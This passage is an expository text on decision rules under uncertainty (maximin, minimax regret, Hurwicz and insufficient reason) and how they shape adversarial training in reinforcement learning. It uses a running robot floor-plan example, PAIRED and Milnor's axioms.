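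### Adversaries that learn

The exact calculation has to visit every state, which rules it out for a robot that learns from camera images. Adversarial training replaces the minimum with a second neural network, which sets the level or disturbs the agent during the episode. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues published an influential early version, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which the adversary applied destabilising forces to simulated robots. (Supervised learning has a relative of this method, which concentrates on whichever group of examples the model handles worst.)

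Robust reinforcement learning has since split into many methods that guard against different things. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, sorts them by how each changes learning, which kind of change in the environment it is claimed to withstand, and which standard algorithm it builds on. It tests each method under conditions common to all methods and under the conditions that method targets.

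Researchers still disagree about how much pessimism is useful. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and points to methods that optimise the average over a chosen quantile of the possible models. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) trains agents from recorded data, and its results suggest that agents trained for the worst case can withstand extreme changes in dynamics better than agents trained to target a percentile of performance. Both assessments may be right, since worst-case training is meant for extreme changes.

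### Impossible levels

An adversary rewarded for the agent's low returns can easily make success impossible. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, an agent receives 1 − 0.9 × M/T for reaching the goal, where M is the number of steps it took and T is the maximum allowed, and 0 for failing. The adversary therefore does best by walling off the goal. Every policy then receives 0, so the learning algorithm has no better behaviour to reinforce and training stalls.

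The maximin agents in these experiments never learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained by domain randomization, and training populations of agents and adversaries did not help. Dennis and colleagues also tested agents from five training runs on hand-designed mazes, with ten trials each. The maximin agents solved Labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and Maze in none, while the agents trained by domain randomization solved neither in any trial.

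Their experiment with the one-legged hopper shows the collapse during training. They first trained the hopper for 100 iterations without an adversary. Then they let an adversary apply torques to its joints, and over 300 iterations they raised the limit on the adversary's strength from a tenth of the hopper's own to equal it. The full-strength adversary drove the hopper's return to zero, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The adversary did this while observing only the time step, not what the hopper was doing. When Dennis and colleagues later varied the hopper's mass and the friction, the resulting policy performed poorly.

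The experiment covers a single task and comes from a paper that proposes a rival method. Dennis and colleagues themselves say that the failure occurs when nobody has carefully tuned the limits on the adversary. A permanently weaker adversary might have produced a robust hopper, so the experiment is better evidence against an unlimited adversary than against adversarial training in general.

Better learning algorithms would not solve the whole problem, because maximin itself can favour a policy that never succeeds. Dennis and colleagues construct a table with two levels, in which one policy earns 0 on both and the other earns 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is one point higher. If the −1 were a 0, the second policy would dominate the first, but maximin would still rank them as equal.

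With infinitely many states, the rule can even permit an option that does worse than another in every state. Mosquera and colleagues give an example where the options and states are integers, and option a has payoff arctan(a − ω) in state ω. Every option's payoffs come arbitrarily close to −π/2, so maximin permits all of them, although option 2 has a higher payoff than option 1 in every state. Mosquera and colleagues do not consider this a defect, since cautious choice does not aim at the best option. A designer probably should, because she would lose nothing on any level by switching from option 1 to option 2.

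### Payoffs that no policy can change

Suppose an insurer pays the designer 200 whenever her robot meets a sealed room, whatever the robot does there. Every payoff on Sealed rises by 200:

| | Open | Maze | Sealed | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 20 | 195 | 20 |
| Search | 60 | 80 | 170 | 60 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Maximin now selects Search instead of Stay, even though the robot has no influence on the payment and the differences between policies on each level are unchanged. The choice under insufficient reason would stay the same, because every policy's average rises by 66.7.

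A defender of maximin can justify the switch if payoffs measure how well things go on one scale for all levels. With the insurance, a sealed room is no longer the worst outcome, so the designer should turn her attention to Open and Maze. But returns in reinforcement learning often aren't on such a scale. If the agent loses a point for every step, for example, even an excellent policy gets lower returns on large floor plans than on small ones. The adversary will then favour the large ones whether or not the agent handles them badly.

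*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) considers a firm that may face a recession or a boom, where any result in the recession is worse than any result in the boom. If one plan pays 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another pays 1 and 10, maximin selects the second plan, however much the first pays in the boom. The paper also shows that when payoffs in the two states do not overlap, as here, the axioms Milnor used to characterise maximin would equally allow the firm to ignore the recession.

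### Limiting the adversary

The usual reply to these objections is to restrict what the adversary can choose. If the designer removes Sealed from the level space, the worst returns are 20 for Sprint, 60 for Search and 0 for Stay, so maximin selects Search. A *mixed policy*, which picks one of the policies at random before the agent meets the level, does better still. With Sprint at 20 percent and Search at 80 percent, the expected return is 68 on both Open and Maze. The adversary's best answer is to play Open 60 percent of the time and Maze 40 percent, which looks like a perfectly reasonable training distribution. (Training on those fixed proportions would not be enough to produce the mixed policy, because Sprint and Search both average 68 on them. The adversary has to keep responding to the agent.)

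In robust Markov decision processes, the designer often starts from a best-guess model and lets the adversary choose any model within a certain distance of it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows when that distance becomes too large, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the best-guess model. Once the permitted distance reaches log(1/p), the adversary can put all the probability on the worst possible next state. If p is 1 in 20, a distance of about 3 is enough. The agent then plans as though a fall with a probability of 1 in 20 were certain, and the best-guess model affects the plan only through which transitions it allows.

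The designer can also restrict the adversary's probability distributions over levels, rather than the levels themselves. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised this approach in 1989 under the name *maxmin expected utility*. The chooser has a set of priors, scores each option by its lowest average payoff under any prior in the set, and selects the option with the highest score. This is maximin if the set contains every possible prior, and ordinary expected-utility maximisation if it contains only one.

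Suppose the designer assumes only that each of the three floor plans has a probability of at least ε. For Sprint and Search, the worst prior that fits this assumption gives Open and Maze a probability of ε each and Sealed the rest. Sprint then scores 130ε − 5, Search scores 200ε − 30, and Stay scores 0. The rule selects Stay from ε = 0 until ε passes 1/26, or just under 4 percent. It then selects Sprint up to ε = 1/3, where the only prior left is the uniform one and the rule coincides with insufficient reason.

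Maxmin expected utility also explains the usual bets on Ellsberg's urns. If the share of black balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, naming either colour has a worst-case chance of winning of only 0.3. The coin raises this to 0.5, so a player with these priors has a reason to pay for it. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken the independence axiom that Sinn relies on, so that it applies only to mixing options with a payoff that is the same in every state.

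Maximin provides no method for choosing the limit. Wald treats the set of possible distributions as a "datum", something the statistician receives along with the problem. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that dynamic programming, the stepwise calculation described above, can solve a rectangular problem if one knows the uncertainty set exactly. In practice the designer has to choose the set. Measurements are her best basis, since she can include every model that her data do not rule out and shrink the set as she collects more. Physical limits, such as the greatest force a person could exert on the robot, are also a good basis. She could instead try several limits and keep the one that gives the best test results, but then she needs test levels that resemble the unknown conditions of use.

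If she excludes a level because it seems too unlikely, she is making the kind of probability judgement that maximin was supposed to avoid. Excluding impossible levels is easier to defend. For a maze, a path-finding program can check whether the agent can reach the goal, although no equally simple test exists for the hopper's torques. But levels that are barely possible cause much the same trouble. Suppose she replaces Sealed with Marathon, an enormous but solvable floor plan on which Sprint earns 2, Search earns 1 and Stay earns 0. Marathon is the worst level for both Sprint and Search, so maximin selects Sprint, which earns one point more than Search on Marathon but 60 fewer on Maze.

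## Minimax regret: train where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible

Savage's rule compares each policy with the best one on the same level, so a single point on Marathon cannot outweigh 60 points on Maze. If U_θ(π) is the return of policy π on level θ, the *regret* of π on θ is

Regret(π, θ) = max_{π′ ∈ Π} U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π)

where Π is the set of policies that count as possible. *Minimax regret* scores each policy by its largest regret on any level and selects the policy with the lowest score. Search has a regret of only 1 on Marathon, and its largest regret is 40, on Open. Sprint has a regret of 60 on Maze, so the rule selects Search.

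The choice is the same with Sealed back in place of Marathon. The best returns on the three floor plans are then 100, 80 and 0, and subtracting each policy's returns from them gives this table:

| | Open | Maze | Sealed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Search | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Stay | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Stay, which maximin selects, now comes last, because on Open it gives up 100 points that Sprint would have earned.

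The economist Jürg Niehans had proposed the same rule in 1948, three years before Savage's review of Wald. In the revised edition of his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) prefers the word "loss". He found "regret" too emotional and thought it wrongly suggested that the chooser eventually learns what the better option would have earned. A robot that takes a slow route through a warehouse has the same regret whether or not it ever finds out that there was a faster one.

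### Levels where nobody could have done better

The most attractive feature of minimax regret is how it treats impossible levels. No policy earns more than 0 on Sealed, so an agent has regret there only if it does worse than it could have. Wasted effort gives Sprint a regret of 5 and Search a regret of 30. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, every failure earns 0 however much the agent moves, so every policy has zero regret on an impossible maze. An adversary trying to raise regret therefore gains nothing by walling off the goal in those mazes.

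This also removes the equilibrium in which the agent plays Stay and the adversary plays Sealed. When the agent plays Stay, the adversary's best response is Open, where the regret is 100. The agent can improve on that level by moving, so it can learn from training there.

More generally, regret doesn't depend on any part of the payoff that the agent can't influence. The insurer's payment of 200 for every sealed room changed the maximin choice from Stay to Search, but it raises every return on Sealed by 200, including the best one, so every regret stays the same. In Savage's example, a tax that depends on the state and not on the act drops out in the same way. So does the reward lost by walking through a large floor plan, as long as even the best policy loses it. In Puppe and Schlag's recession example, minimax regret selects the plan that maximin rejects, because that plan falls short of the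 other by at most 1, while the plan maximin selects falls short by as much as 10.

Savage considers maximin "utterly untenable" for statistics because it can make evidence worthless. Suppose someone owns a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 in either case. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The maximin choice is to replace it, because the worst payoff is then −1 rather than −10. Now suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, with a test that is right 90 percent of the time. If she follows the test and the ladder is defective, her expected payoff is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. That is worse than −1, so the maximin choice is still to replace the ladder, whatever the result of the test. The same is true of any test that could pass a defective ladder.

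Under minimax regret, the agent uses the test. Throwing the ladder away without testing it has a regret of 2 if the ladder was sound. Testing it and acting on the result has a regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound, so the largest regret falls from 2 to 0.9. This matters for agents that can investigate a level before acting. Under maximin, a robot may have no reason to check whether a door is locked, because its worst case is a locked door whether or not it checks.

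### When the guarantee is worth having

Savage does not think minimax regret is defensible in every case. His counterexample is an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet has a regret of 1 if they are not obsolete, and refusing it has a regret of 1 if they are. Tossing a coin to decide therefore minimizes the maximum regret, although almost anyone at the time would have thought it a bad bet.

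Savage finds the rule acceptable when the smallest achievable value of the largest regret, which he calls L\*, is small compared with what other serious options could lose. He imagines defending his choice to someone who has a broker's tip that another option is better. He can reply that his choice will lose at most L\* compared with the best option, whatever the facts are, while the other option might lose many times as much. Savage admits that his own probabilities might also favour the other option. But if he isn't sure enough of those probabilities to act on them, he may prefer a small, certain limit on the loss to a better average that he only half believes in.

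According to Savage, L\* is often small in practice because the loss from making observations is often small compared with what is at stake. The same reasoning applies to an agent with memory. Suppose an agent sets off like Sprint, switches to searching when it meets a wall, and gives up when it has tried every opening. If it earns 95 on Open, 70 on Maze and −10 on Sealed, its largest regret is 10, compared with 40 for Search. When the agent can quickly find out which level it is on, minimax regret requires very little sacrifice. The rule is hardest to defend when the agent has to commit before it can do so.

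A designer who has good probabilities for some of the unknowns shouldn't discard them. Savage describes a manufacturer of paper napkins who doesn't know how good his product is or how the public will react to its quality. Applying the rule strictly to both unknowns would take him out of the napkin business. Savage thinks manufacturers in this position use their own probabilities for the public's reaction and methods like minimax regret for the product's quality. The equivalent in training is to draw some parameters from a distribution the designer trusts and let an adversary choose the others.

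Minimising the largest regret can also mean giving up large improvements elsewhere for a small one in the worst case. Savage discusses an example by Herman Rubin in which someone sees n tosses of a biased coin and estimates its probability of heads, p. The regret is the expected squared error, since anyone who knew p would have no error. The usual estimate is the share of heads in the tosses, and the minimax estimate moves that share slightly towards one half. With 100,000 tosses, this lowers the expected squared error by 0.64 percent if p is exactly one half. Once p is more than about 0.04 away from one half, the usual estimate is better, and its relative advantage grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Savage concludes that the rule is "at best a rule of thumb", and in his 1971 preface to the new edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

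Economists viewed minimax regret more favourably. Charles Manski has argued for using it to choose between medical treatments or public programmes when the data do not settle which one works better. Stoye (2011) gives a common set of axiomatic foundations for the main rules of statistical decision theory. He finds that the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which Sinn also uses to defend insufficient reason, favours minimax regret over maximin.

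### Mixed policies

So far the designer has had to choose one of the three policies. If she can choose a mixed policy, she can get the largest regret well below 40. Suppose that the agent plays Sprint with probability 0.4 and Search with probability 0.6. Its expected regret is

- 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 40 = 24 on Open,
- 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 0 = 24 on Maze,
- 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20 on Sealed.

The mixture helps because Sprint and Search have their largest regrets on different levels. On each level, the agent's regret is the average of the two, and both averages are below 40.

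No other mixture has a lower maximum regret. If the adversary plays Open with probability 0.6 and Maze with probability 0.4, Sprint has an average regret of 0.4 × 60 = 24, Search has 0.6 × 40 = 24, and Stay has 92. Every mixture of the three therefore averages at least 24, so it must have a regret of at least 24 on Open or on Maze. The adversary can't force a higher regret, because the agent's mixture has a regret of at most 24 on every level. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, in which the adversary never plays Sealed even though it is still in the level space.

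The number 24 is also the average amount the agent would gain from knowing each level in advance. On the adversary's distribution, it would average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 with that knowledge, but can average at most 68 without it. The adversary has picked the distribution that makes this gain largest.

Bayesians see no point in mixing, because the average return of a mixture can't exceed the average return of its best component. Savage accepts this but notes that statisticians mix all the time when they take random samples. In one of his examples, someone has three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess the denomination of the odd one out. The penalty is 8 for a wrong guess and 1 for looking at one coin first. Guessing at random without looking has a largest regret of 4. Always looking at the first coin raises this to 5, because that coin may be the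 odd one, and the only way to guard against that is still to guess at random. Looking at a randomly chosen coin and guessing the opposite denomination is wrong only a third of the time, so the largest regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.7.

The limit of 24 is an average over the random choice. If the designer draws Sprint and the floor plan turns out to be Maze, the robot's regret is 60. For a single robot in a single warehouse, she may reasonably prefer Search, whose regret is at most 40, to a random draw.

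### The final training distribution is not enough

A designer might run the adversarial training once, save the adversary's distribution of 60 percent Open and 40 percent Maze, and train a new agent on it from scratch. This may well produce Sprint, whose largest regret is 60. Sprint and Search both average 68 on that distribution, so maximising average return does not favour either one over the other or over a mixture of the two. If the saved distribution is slightly off and gives Open 61 percent, Sprint is the only best answer, averaging 68.8 compared with 67.8 for Search.

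After the designer removed Sealed, maximin led to the same training distribution, but the agent played Sprint with probability 0.2 under maximin and 0.4 under minimax regret. The distributions match because regret differs from return only by a fixed amount on each level, so the same mix of levels leaves the agent indifferent between Sprint and Search. Two rules can therefore lead to the same training distribution but require different policies.

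So the guarantee holds for the agent's equilibrium strategy, but not for every policy that does well against the adversary's strategy. Even if the adversary keeps responding while the agent learns, the agent may cycle between policies. When it plays Sprint, the adversary switches to Maze, where the agent learns Search. The adversary then switches to Open, where the agent learns Sprint again. If the designer stops training at an arbitrary moment, she may get either policy. Saving copies of the agent throughout training and drawing one at random would be closer to the equilibrium, provided that the copies contain Sprint and Search in roughly the right proportions.

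### Tasks with clear success and failure

Dennis and colleagues prove a stronger result for tasks in which the agent either succeeds or fails. Their Theorem 1 has three conditions:

1. Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is better than every failure.
2. The gap between the classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread within either class. That is, it exceeds both S_max − S_min and F_max − F_min.
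3. Some policy succeeds on every level on which any policy can succeed.

If these hold, every policy that minimax regret selects also succeeds wherever success is possible.

To prove this, let the reliable policy be the one from the third condition. On a solvable level, both it and the best policy succeed, so its regret is at most the spread among successes. On an unsolvable level, both fail, so its regret is at most the spread among failures. By the second condition, its largest regret is therefore smaller than the gap. A policy that minimises the largest regret can do no worse, so its largest regret is also smaller than the gap. If that policy failed on a solvable level, its return there would be at most F_max and the best policy's would be at least S_min, so its regret would be at least the gap. It therefore cannot fail on any solvable level.

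The two payoff tables in which maximin and insufficient reason pick policies that fail satisfy these conditions, with successes between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0. In the first, maximin selects policy A for the sake of a single point:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the second, insufficient reason selects one of the five policies that fail somewhere:

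| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Minimax regret selects B in the first table and A in the second, and in both cases its choice succeeds wherever success is possible.

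The theorem doesn't extend to mixed policies. In the second table, an agent that picks one of B to F at random has an expected regret of only 20 on every level, lower than A's 25, but it also fails one time in five on every level. Its expected return of 80 is in the success range only because it averages four successes with one failure. Such averages can also fall between the success and failure classes, which violates the theorem's first condition. This limits how well the theorem applies to reinforcement learning, which often produces policies that choose their actions at random to some degree.

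The second condition is also stricter than it looks, and the maze task of Dennis and colleagues does not meet it. A successful agent there loses up to 0.9 of its reward of 1, in proportion to the time it takes. Rewards for success therefore range from 0.1 to nearly 1, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure. Suppose that a hasty policy uses a tenth of the allowed time on an easy maze and earns 0.91, but fails on a hard one. A thorough policy uses all the time on the easy maze and earns 0.10, then solves the hard one in 80 percent of the time and earns 0.28. If these are the only two policies, the largest regret is 0.81 for the thorough policy and 0.28 for the hasty one, so minimax regret selects the hasty policy even though it fails on the hard maze.

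The designer can fix this by making speed matter less. If she lowers the maximum deduction from 0.9 to below 0.5, the spread among successes is smaller than the gap, and the second condition holds. The theorem is perhaps most useful as advice on how to write the reward. If she wants reliability above all, the bonus for good performance has to be smaller than the reward for completing the task.

### A second agent as the benchmark

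PAIRED estimates the best possible return using a second agent, called the *antagonist*. The antagonist and the adversary both aim to make the antagonist's return exceed the agent's by as much as possible. By Theorem 2, if the three are in equilibrium and the antagonist's policy and the adversary's level are *jointly* a best response to the agent, then the agent is playing a minimax regret policy.

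The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player, who picks both a level and a policy to play on it. This player gains whatever the agent loses, so the three-player game becomes a two-player zero-sum game. The player's best response to any given agent is to pick the level where the agent's regret is highest and the best policy for that level, which makes the payoff the agent's true largest regret. In an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, each side's strategy gives it the best guarantee available. For the agent, this means its largest regret is as small as possible.

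The word "jointly" is essential. Suppose that the agent and the antagonist both play Stay and the adversary plays Sealed. Neither the agent nor the antagonist can gain by switching alone, because moving in a sealed room takes effort and earns nothing. The adversary can't gain by switching alone either, because when both agents play Stay, their returns are equal on every level. This is an equilibrium in which the agent has learned to do nothing, as under maximin. The assumption rules it out because the adversary and the antagonist could gain 100 by switching together to Open and Sprint.

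Without the assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because it could always copy the antagonist. This is also true when both stand still, so it does not ensure that the agent's policy is any good. They infer that a capable antagonist would lead the agent to a minimax regret policy even without coordination. The antagonist would then have to be nearly the best on every level at once, and none of the three policies in the running example is. In the equilibrium that meets the assumption, the antagonist plays Sprint when the level is Open and Search when it is Maze, so its policy has to vary with the level. Theorem 2 also describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents does not always converge.

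### Options that nobody chooses

The main theoretical objection to minimax regret comes from the statistician Herman Chernoff, who published it in 1954. The choice between two options can depend on a third option that the chooser rejects. Suppose that the designer learns of another policy, Gamble, which charges at the goal at a reckless speed. It earns 130 on Open, −60 on Maze and −50 on Sealed. The best possible return on Open rises from 100 to 130, which adds 30 to the regret of every other policy there:

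| | Open | Maze | Sealed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 30 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Search | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Stay | 130 | 80 | 0 | 130 |
| Gamble | 0 | 140 | 50 | 140 |

Gamble has the largest regret, so the rule doesn't select it. But adding it changes the choice from Search to Sprint, even though neither policy's returns have changed. Savage compares this to a customer who is about to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has goose, and asks for duck.

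Mixing reduces the effect but does not remove it. The best mixture of Sprint and Search now plays Sprint with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, and its largest regret is 42. The adversary still plays Open 60 percent of the time and Maze 40 percent, so the final training distribution alone does not reveal that Gamble changed anything.

Savage agrees that the rule therefore can't identify the "best" option, but he knows of nobody who claims it does. A chooser who wants a consistent ranking that also respects dominance-like principles ends up with personal probabilities and might as well be a Bayesian. He sees minimax regret as a tool for when those probabilities are too vague to use. This reply concedes a lot, because it means the designer shouldn't take the rule's choice between Search and Sprint as a judgment about which is better.

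Savage's other reply is more interesting for a team of engineers. He suggests that a group whose members hold different beliefs could use the rule as a compromise. The columns of the table then represent the members, and a member's regret is how much worse the group's choice looks to her than the one she would have made. Under this reading, it seems natural that an option the group doesn't choose can still change its decision. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available, because those who would love goose now have more to give up. Savage also sees drawbacks. Ten engineers who expect open rooms count for no more than one who expects mazes, and every member has a reason to exaggerate.

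Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tries to fix the rule. He lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and notes that none of the common rules has them all. He gives conditions on the decision problem under which an iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, and shows by examples that these conditions are necessary. The fix therefore works only for some problems, and a designer would first have to check that hers meets the conditions.

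The objection has practical consequences because the comparison set Π is partly a design choice. A new policy affects the regrets of the others only if it beats all of them on at least one level, but a reckless policy could easily do that. If Gamble earns its 130 by knocking over shelves, and the reward function ignores the damage, the designer would never install it and should not measure her robot against it. She can exclude it by penalizing the damage in the reward function or by holding the antagonist to the same safety limits as the agent.

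Other, less obvious choices include whether to give the antagonist a larger network, a better memory or more time than the agent. Dennis and colleagues considered giving the agent fewer steps than the antagonist, because they thought this might make the regret signal less noisy. If the antagonist could see the whole maze and the agent only a small patch, the agent would have regret that it could never remove by learning. Each of these choices raises the benchmark on some levels more than on others, and so affects which levels the adversary selects and which policy counts as best.

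The most principled option is to let Π contain every policy that the agent could carry out with the same sensors, time and limits on its behaviour. No new policies can then turn up later, so Chernoff's reversal can only happen if the robot changes. If the designer fits faster motors, for example, the best return on open floor plans may rise more than the best return in mazes. Search could then have a higher maximum regret than Sprint, even if both policies' returns stay the same.

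## What each rule gives up: the axioms

The designer's choice of policy changed under insufficient reason when she counted red and blue mazes separately, under maximin when an insurer paid her for sealed rooms, and under minimax regret when she learned of a policy she would never install. These changes violate axioms that Milnor used to compare the rules. No rule satisfies all of his axioms, so she has to decide which violation matters least for her purpose.

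### The axioms

Milnor's axioms concern the way a rule ranks the policies in a decision table. Continuity, linearity and symmetry, which ignores the names of levels and policies, carry over from Maskin's characterisation of insufficient reason. *Ordering* now requires only that the ranking covers every pair of policies and contains no cycles. In the form in which he and Puppe and Schlag restate them, the other axioms are:

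- *Strong domination*: a policy with a higher return than another on every level ranks above it.
- *Row adjunction*: adding a policy does not change how the existing policies rank against each other.
- *Column linearity*: adding the same number to every policy's return on one level does not change the ranking.
- *Column duplication*: adding an exact copy of a level does not change the ranking.
- *Convexity*: if two policies rank equally, tossing a fair coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.

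Two more rules belong in the comparison. *Maximax* selects the policy with the highest best return, which is Sprint in the floor-plan example. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximax and maximin in 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains, his rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes:

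α × (best return) + (1 − α) × (worst return)

The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1. Sprint scores 105α − 5, Search scores 110α − 30 and Stay scores 0. The rule therefore selects Stay when α is below 1/21, or just under 5 percent, and Sprint when α is above that, but never Search.

The table below compares the rules when there are finitely many levels and policies. Its last row is admissibility, which is stronger than strong domination because it also applies when the dominating policy ties on some levels.

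| | Insufficient reason | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz (0 < α < 1) | Maximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, symmetry, strong domination, continuity, linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Column linearity | Yes | **No** | Yes | **No** | **No** |
| Column duplication | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** |
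| Admissibility | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

The two optimistic rules fail convexity because tossing a coin between two policies can lower the best-case payoff. For example, if two policies each earn 100 on a different level and 0 everywhere else, they tie under maximax, but a coin toss between them averages at most 50 on any level.

According to Maskin, Milnor also proved which axioms single out particular rules. Only insufficient reason satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. If continuity and column duplication replace column linearity, adding convexity leaves only maximin. Adding linearity instead of convexity leaves the Hurwicz rules, which range from maximin to maximax.

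Minimax regret requires her to weaken row adjunction so that it applies only to new policies that do not beat all the others on any level. Puppe and Schlag outline the proof. Column linearity lets her shift all the returns on a level by the same amount, so she can make the best return equal on every level. A policy with a larger maximum regret then has a lower worst return, so the argument for maximin now leads to minimax regret.

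### Why no rule satisfies them all

*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives a short proof that column duplication conflicts with some ordinary conditions. Suppose policy A earns 2 on Open and 1 on Maze, while B earns 1 on Open and 2 on Maze.

1. By symmetry, A and B tie.
2. Split Maze into a red and a blue version. By column duplication, A and B still tie.
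3. Add a policy C that earns 2 on Open, 2 on the red maze and 1 on the blue maze. By row adjunction, A and B still tie.

| | Open | Red maze | Blue maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

4. C has the same returns as B with Open and the blue maze swapped, so B and C tie by symmetry and row adjunction.
5. By ordering, A and C tie as well. But C does better than A on the red maze and equally well elsewhere, which violates admissibility.

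A few more steps produce a conflict among Milnor's own axioms. By column linearity, the designer can subtract the returns that A and C have in common, so an extra point on the red maze doesn't improve a policy's rank. By symmetry, the same is true of every level. She can then add a point on Open, the red maze and the blue maze in turn without improving the policy's rank. But the resulting policy beats the original on every level, so strong domination requires it to rank higher.

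Gustafsson concludes that critics can't reject insufficient reason merely because it depends on how one divides up the states. Every rival that avoids this dependence violates one of the other conditions. Leximin, for example, breaks maximin's ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst and so on. It satisfies admissibility, but its choices, unlike maximin's, can change when states are duplicated.

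Some violations of the axioms are worse than others. Maximin and minimax regret violate admissibility only by tying a dominated policy with one that dominates it. For example, a clumsy version of Sprint that earns 90 on Open instead of 100 has the same worst return (−5) and the same largest regret (60) as Sprint, and the designer can discard the clumsy version. Insufficient reason, by contrast, reversed a ranking when Maze was split in two, putting Search almost 14 points ahead. Ties can still be harmful, because a single impossible maze makes all policies tie under maximin if every failure earns 0.

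Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Whether the two mazes are different levels would then depend on what the robot can see. They are different levels for a robot that sees colours, because a policy that stops at red walls gets different returns on them, but the same level for a colour-blind robot. He admits that the number of states would probably grow enormously, and with camera images almost any visible detail would create new levels.

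By contrast, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz 1977, first published in 1972) does not presuppose a fixed list of states. In Maskin's presentation, the theorem combines column duplication with ordering, row adjunction, symmetry and a very weak form of dominance. The choice can then depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. The reason is in the proof above, where A and C have the same best and worst returns and tie, although C's return on the red maze is as high as possible and A's is as low as possible. A policy with a return on that maze in between theirs must tie with both.

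A designer who wants neither the list of levels nor the list of policies to matter therefore has to ignore everything between the best and worst levels, even when there are 10⁴⁷ mazes.

### Training for the optimistic rules

Under maximax, Λ(π) is the level on which the agent currently gets its highest return. The adversary becomes a helper, so the agent practises what it already does best, and training can easily get stuck. If the agent plays Search, the helper chooses Maze, where Search is the best policy, and neither can raise the return by changing alone. Their return is 80, although Sprint on Open would give 100.

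Under the Hurwicz rule, Λ(π) puts probability α on the agent's best level and 1 − α on its worst. An agent that plays Sprint would train only on open rooms and sealed rooms, never on mazes.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proposes a rule that also gives weight to the intermediate outcomes. The chooser assigns one weight to the worst outcome, another to the second-worst and so on, and the weights sum to 1. Equal weights give insufficient reason, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from worst to best, Sprint scores 23.5 and Search scores 19. If every weight is positive, the rule satisfies admissibility, so by Gustafsson's proof it must violate column duplication.

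The corresponding training method seems sensible because half of the episodes use the level on which the agent does worst, while the other levels stay in training. But the axiomatic case for the rule needs a correction. One axiom requires that if a ties with b, and a′ ties with b′, then a + a′ ties with b + b′. The rule violates this when there are two levels, with a weight of 0.7 on the worse return and 0.3 on the better one. Returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1) each tie with a constant return of 0.3, but their sum is a constant return of 1, which doesn't tie with 0.6. The proof works if the axiom covers only options whose returns rank the levels in the same order.

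### Which axioms to demand of a training method

A designer with defensible probabilities should reject symmetry, since she has a reason to treat levels differently. Expected return under her probabilities satisfies every other axiom, as long as copies of a level divide its probability between them. The conflict arises only for a designer who has no such probabilities.

She will find column linearity hard to reject, because a gain or loss that no policy can influence gives her no reason to prefer one policy to another. The exception is when returns measure harm on a common scale and she cares most about the worst harm, which is the case that favours maximin.

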